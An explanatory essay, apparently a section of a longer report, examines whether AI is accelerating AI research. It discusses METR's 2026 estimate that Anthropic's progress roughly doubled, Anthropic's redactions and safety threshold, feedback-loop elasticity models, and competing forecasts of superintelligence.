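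Some research is hard to check, however much effort goes into it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on AI safety could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss. Claims about why a training method works, or what it will do in a much larger model, could have the same problem.

Famous mathematical problems also come with a clear question. In 1998, for example, the mathematician Stephen Smale included the Jacobian conjecture in his list of problems for the next century, so mathematicians already knew what a solution would have to show and why it would matter. No one had given the inventors of the transformer a comparable question. METR similarly notes that even when a discovery seems to need no expert help, people may have used their expertise earlier, when they chose the problem and trained the model,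 or later, when they verified the solution.

Mathematical ability could still help AI research directly, since a proof can settle some questions about algorithms. The results so far are modest. AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, but people made every improvement to the best proven bound on how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices.

### Where discovery has sped up

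If AI systems were making many important discoveries, the overall rate of discovery should rise, whether or not anyone credited them. In August 2026, METR looked for such a rise in public records. The clearest increase was in software security. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI systems demonstrably found 18 of the 39. METR also found a probable but harder-to-measure acceleration in mathematics, where the number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July.

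Optimisation, the area closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, data compression and nanoGPT, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI systems had made five credited contributions to nanoGPT, but these accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. In image recognition, an AI system cut the record training time by about 23 per cent, which was not unusually large by historical standards. Stockfish had accepted one change credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

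METR finds this puzzling, because a team reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on finding optimisations, or the remaining optimisations may be harder for language models. AI companies also have good reason to keep training improvements secret. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing leading AI models, so outsiders can't use its full ability for this work.

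The companies keep much of their work secret, so the public record is a poor guide to what happens inside them. Secrecy explains much less about Stockfish, whose developers work in the open, although few people may have paid to run AI systems on it. METR's data also end in August 2026 and barely cover the newest models.

### Growth spurts

Suppose that AI systems become excellent at tuning while people still have to find the new methods. Progress could then come in one of the growth spurts described earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues illustrate with this equation:

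1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Here *A* is the overall efficiency of training, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of two essential parts of training. The computing power each part needs is 1 divided by its efficiency, so the equation adds the two amounts. Suppose both parts start with an efficiency of 2, which makes *A* equal to 1, and AI systems can improve only the second part.

| Total improvement in *A*₂ | *A*₂ | *A* | Effect on *A* of another 1% gain in *A*₂ |
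|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The first doubling of *A*₂ makes training a third more efficient, but going from a tenfold to a hundredfold improvement adds only 9 per cent, and *A* can never exceed 2. The feedback also weakens, because better training produces better AI researchers only if *A* rises. Eventually, further discoveries about the second part no longer help to produce the next ones.

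At that point, overall progress depends almost entirely on the neglected part. Doubling *A*₁ when *A*₂ is 200 would raise *A* from 1.98 to 3.92. Overall progress would therefore return to roughly the pace at which people could improve the first part. AlphaEvolve's kernel is an extreme case, because it took up only about 5 per cent of the training time to begin with.

People could easily mistake the early part of a growth spurt for the start of runaway self-improvement. They could not tell the two apart by speed. They would have to know which parts of training AI systems were improving and how much of the total cost the other parts made up.

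The equation assumes the two parts stay separate and AI systems never learn to improve the first. A breakthrough could change this by replacing the slow part. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a narrow system might find one by accident. For example, while trying to raise a benchmark score, it could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm might help with many abilities the benchmark did not measure.

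### What would count as a model-made breakthrough

A convincing case would have to meet four conditions:

1. People set only a broad goal, such as training a better model with the same computing power, and complete records show that the AI system chose the approach.
2. The advance changes how models learn or what they can learn from. Faster code or better settings would not be enough.
3. Its advantage holds or grows over several sizes of training run, including one close to the largest, and another team gets the same result.
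4. It leads to further improvements that the older method could not deliver.

The third condition would rule out methods like the one that scored 0.78 in small models but brought almost no improvement in Claude Sonnet 4. A method that saved 5 per cent of the computing power at every size would be useful tuning. If the saving rose from 50 per cent in small runs to 90 per cent in large ones, the method would look much more like the transformer.

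The fourth condition takes longest to check. Epoch AI could detect the effect of reasoning models because several measures of ability began to rise faster after those models appeared. A similar change after a discovery by an AI system would be strong evidence that the condition had been met, unless a sudden increase in computing power explained it.

Researchers could also test this without waiting for a new breakthrough. They could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the computing power and benchmarks of that time, and ask it to improve language models. If it arrived at something like the transformer, it would have made a breakthrough whose value everyone already knows. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be weaker simply from having less text to train on. The researchers would also have to report how many attempts they made and who picked out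 the successful one, since someone who already knows that the transformer works could recognise it much more easily among thousands of proposals.

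## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research without making breakthroughs, because most research consists of smaller steps such as writing code, running experiments and finding mistakes. The best evidence that it already does comes from Anthropic. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, studied the company's internal data in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests a working feedback loop, but such a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

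### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on more than eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

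METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but it accepted free tokens from Anthropic and used them mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

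| Analysis | Pace of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in one year. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program or person can check. METR is uncertain how performance on these tasks relates to wider abilities.

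METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has sped up less than it seems. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make comparing Anthropic with them misleading.

Benchmarks also stop measuring improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly, and METR notes that this is happening to Anthropic's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports a similar problem with public models, whose abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. An index can also miss areas where progress is steady. When Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models, it found it in three of four measures.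 The exception was WeirdML, a machine learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

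Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

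Anthropic's redactions matter most for the question of what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and stresses that this figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic removed the reasons for it. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first rose.

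If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and put this about five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's scenario of very rapid progress.

Many specialists had expected much less. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave it 8 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

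The speed-up seems to come mainly from people working with AI. METR found that AI systems working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

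### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's own figures show larger gains. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adds to its products and systems, and the typical engineer contributes eight times as much code as in earlier years. On the hardest and least clearly defined coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of how much models can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The technology site Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

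The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of progress. If engineers used Claude to produce the code they would have written anyway, in the same time, the share could reach 80 per cent without research getting any faster. The amount of code is a little more informative, but Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The extra code may be needlessly long, or do things that nobody would have bothered with before.

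The increase in code may still reflect a real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as useful and concise as before. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

To see where such a result comes from, suppose research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work. Writing eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If the average new line is worth a quarter as much as an old one, useful code has only doubled, and output is multiplied by √2, or about 1.4. The answer depends heavily on the value of a line of code, which Anthropic has not published.

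Asking staff avoids this problem but creates others. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's author explains that the Anthropic figure, taken literally, would mean AI assistance is as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought so large an effect very unlikely.

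METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that the survey helped to support that conclusion.

Randomised trials should provide better evidence. In early 2025 METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, who took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the follow-up trial, with newer tools, became unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained less from it, so the results likely understated the benefit. METR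 had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble measuring working time when a developer ran several agents at once.

The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding agents has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

A company's interests could lead it to overstate or understate its figures. Reporting rapid progress attracts investors, but it can also bring stricter regulation or trigger the company's own safety rules.

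### Anthropic's threshold

One of those rules concerns this very question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) gives its two conditions, as of July 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
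2. The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

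METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was stating in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the published report that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

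That is a reasonable reading, though METR's numbers neither confirm it nor rule it out. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. METR also used Anthropic's general trend from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. In any case, a company could meet the threshold without being close to a runaway, for example if its pace doubled once and then stayed constant.

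### A test with three elasticities

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating on its own, Cunningham and colleagues follow the feedback loop through three links. They measure each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

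The return to research, *r*, is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1 per cent rise in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives an *r* of 1.

The response of capability to efficiency is how much better models get when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues define capability so that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by the same factor. They estimate the response from how scores rise with the computing power used in training, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The result is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

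That leaves the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI systems improve by one point. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.15

Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, one doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

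Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from self-reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If the later models made staff four times as productive, the gain was about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. With this figure, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only 48 per cent, and progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

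The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and their labour is only one input to research. But the latest points may have helped more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent estimate. If the return to research were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent. That is below 9 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. More recent self-reports also come closer to the 15 per cent threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now speak informally of a 12-fold gain from internal models, which would be almost 17 per cent a point over the same 16 points. But those models are stronger than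 Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points and the rate per point is lower.

### Twice as fast below the threshold

METR's finding may seem to contradict this test, but a loop with a strength of only 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress. Suppose a company hires people and buys chips that raise its research effort by 1 per cent. With a return to research of 1, algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Better algorithms produce better AI researchers, which add another 0.5 per cent to research effort. That leads to a further 0.5 per cent of efficiency, then 0.25 per cent, and so on:

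1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 2

The company ends up with twice the improvement that its new people and chips would have produced without the loop. If it keeps adding them at a steady rate, its progress settles at twice the pace it would otherwise have. In general, a loop of strength *s* multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), as long as *s* is below 1. The strength of 0.56 gives a factor of 2.3. A strength of 0.8 would give a factor of 5, which might look much like a runaway.

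All of these speed-ups depend on the company adding people and chips from outside the loop. Without those additions, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. Progress would keep accelerating without them only if the loop's strength were above 1.

A single improvement in tools could also double the pace of AI research for a while. If coding agents then stopped getting better, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace as ideas got harder to find.

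METR's estimate is therefore equally compatible with a loop well below the threshold and with the early stage of a stronger one, since progress must become twice as fast before it can become ten or a hundred times as fast.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that the second possibility deserves serious attention, starting with how much faster human researchers would have to work for Anthropic's overall progress to double.

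Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. Computing power did not grow any faster than before, so all of the acceleration must come from algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

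Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a 4- to 9-fold increase. Several months of faster progress have also used up ideas more quickly, so the required increase is now larger, perhaps 10-fold. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, but this estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

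A 10-fold gain in this sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. It is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a gain by hiring more people, no matter how many.

If AI keeps improving and speeds researchers up further, each gain makes the next one arrive sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is less extreme. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

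One year of data at roughly double speed is consistent with three different outcomes, depending on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If every further two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubled the speed, the doublings would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and the pace would pass any limit within two years. If each doubling needed twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take 12 months. If AI had already given most of the help it can give, the pace would stay near its present level.

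### Other explanations for Anthropic's data

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a LessWrong comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have sped up later than OpenAI. Progress at the leading edge became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost all of the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If reinforcement learning had caused one acceleration and coding agents had then caused another, one might expect each company to have doubled its pace twice, but neither has.

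This explanation accounts for two similar events with one cause, and it fits both METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and its view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for the following year, since METR attributes most of the remaining speed-up to AI. But METR's reasons are secret, so outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

The data could also contain a sudden jump. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, belonged to a new and larger class of models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model may have used more computing power than the usual trend predicts, in which case later progress could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to the company's own benchmarks.

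According to Mowshowitz, the data from public models alone could reasonably be read as a jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress. METR's data on unreleased models count against that reading, and including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. In that case, the continuing speedup would be real but smaller than METR's main estimate.

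METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments probably also drove part of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less than Cotra's calculation implies, because that calculation attributes all the additional progress in algorithms to researchers' labour.

The same uncertainty limits what can be inferred about bottlenecks from METR's finding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the twofold speed-up as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments limits research. With ρ at −1 in the earlier formula, for instance, extra labour could at most double research effort on a fixed stock of chips, and Cotra's estimate for algorithms is already above that. But Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, and if the company ran many more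 experiments in 2026, its progress is weaker evidence of what labour can achieve alone. Davidson also accepts that shortages could appear later, or that better algorithms could require ever larger training runs.

In Davidson's view, METR's finding strongly suggests that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raises the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. The clearest change is in the link between capability and research labour, where a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in labour.

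Even fully automated AI research might not quickly lead to superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objects that they model the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI with those broader abilities as one more stage of AI research. People who expect slower progress dispute this step because it may require data from fields where results are hard to collect or check. METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research, so its report doesn't address their objection.

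### What would decide between them

The most direct test would measure how much research productivity rises with each point of capability. Anthropic could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, then compare what they achieve over several weeks. If the models were five points apart, a gain of 15 per cent a point would make the teams with the newest model about twice as productive as the others, while a gain of 9 per cent a point would make them about 1.5 times as productive. Recruiting would be easier than in METR's trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising.

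Spending records offer another way to estimate how much research effort rises with AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that the rise from each extra point of capability should roughly equal the product of two numbers. The first is the percentage increase in copies of the same AI system that would be worth as much as the extra point, which older studies put at 15 to 30 per cent. The second is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even using the 30 per cent figure, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. No leading company publishes the share. If agents still take up a tenth of Anthropic's research budget, the loop is probably far too weak to sustain itself. If they take up most of it, Cotra's extrapolation becomes much harder to dismiss.

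Researchers could test Tadepalli's explanation using quarterly figures for the computing power used in experiments. An outside group could find out whether 1.4 or 1.9 is closer to the truth by running old and new models from every company on tasks that none of the models had seen.

Some of the evidence is in the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version. Letting several independent groups read it confidentially would protect Anthropic's methods and still show whether others agree with the 80 per cent figure.

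The next year of scores will also help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI went through earlier, its models should keep improving at about the present rate. Under Cotra's extrapolation, the rate should rise noticeably within months. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run could itself slow improvement, so a flat stretch in early 2027 would be weak evidence against a strengthening loop, while a further rise despite the delay would be strong evidence for one.
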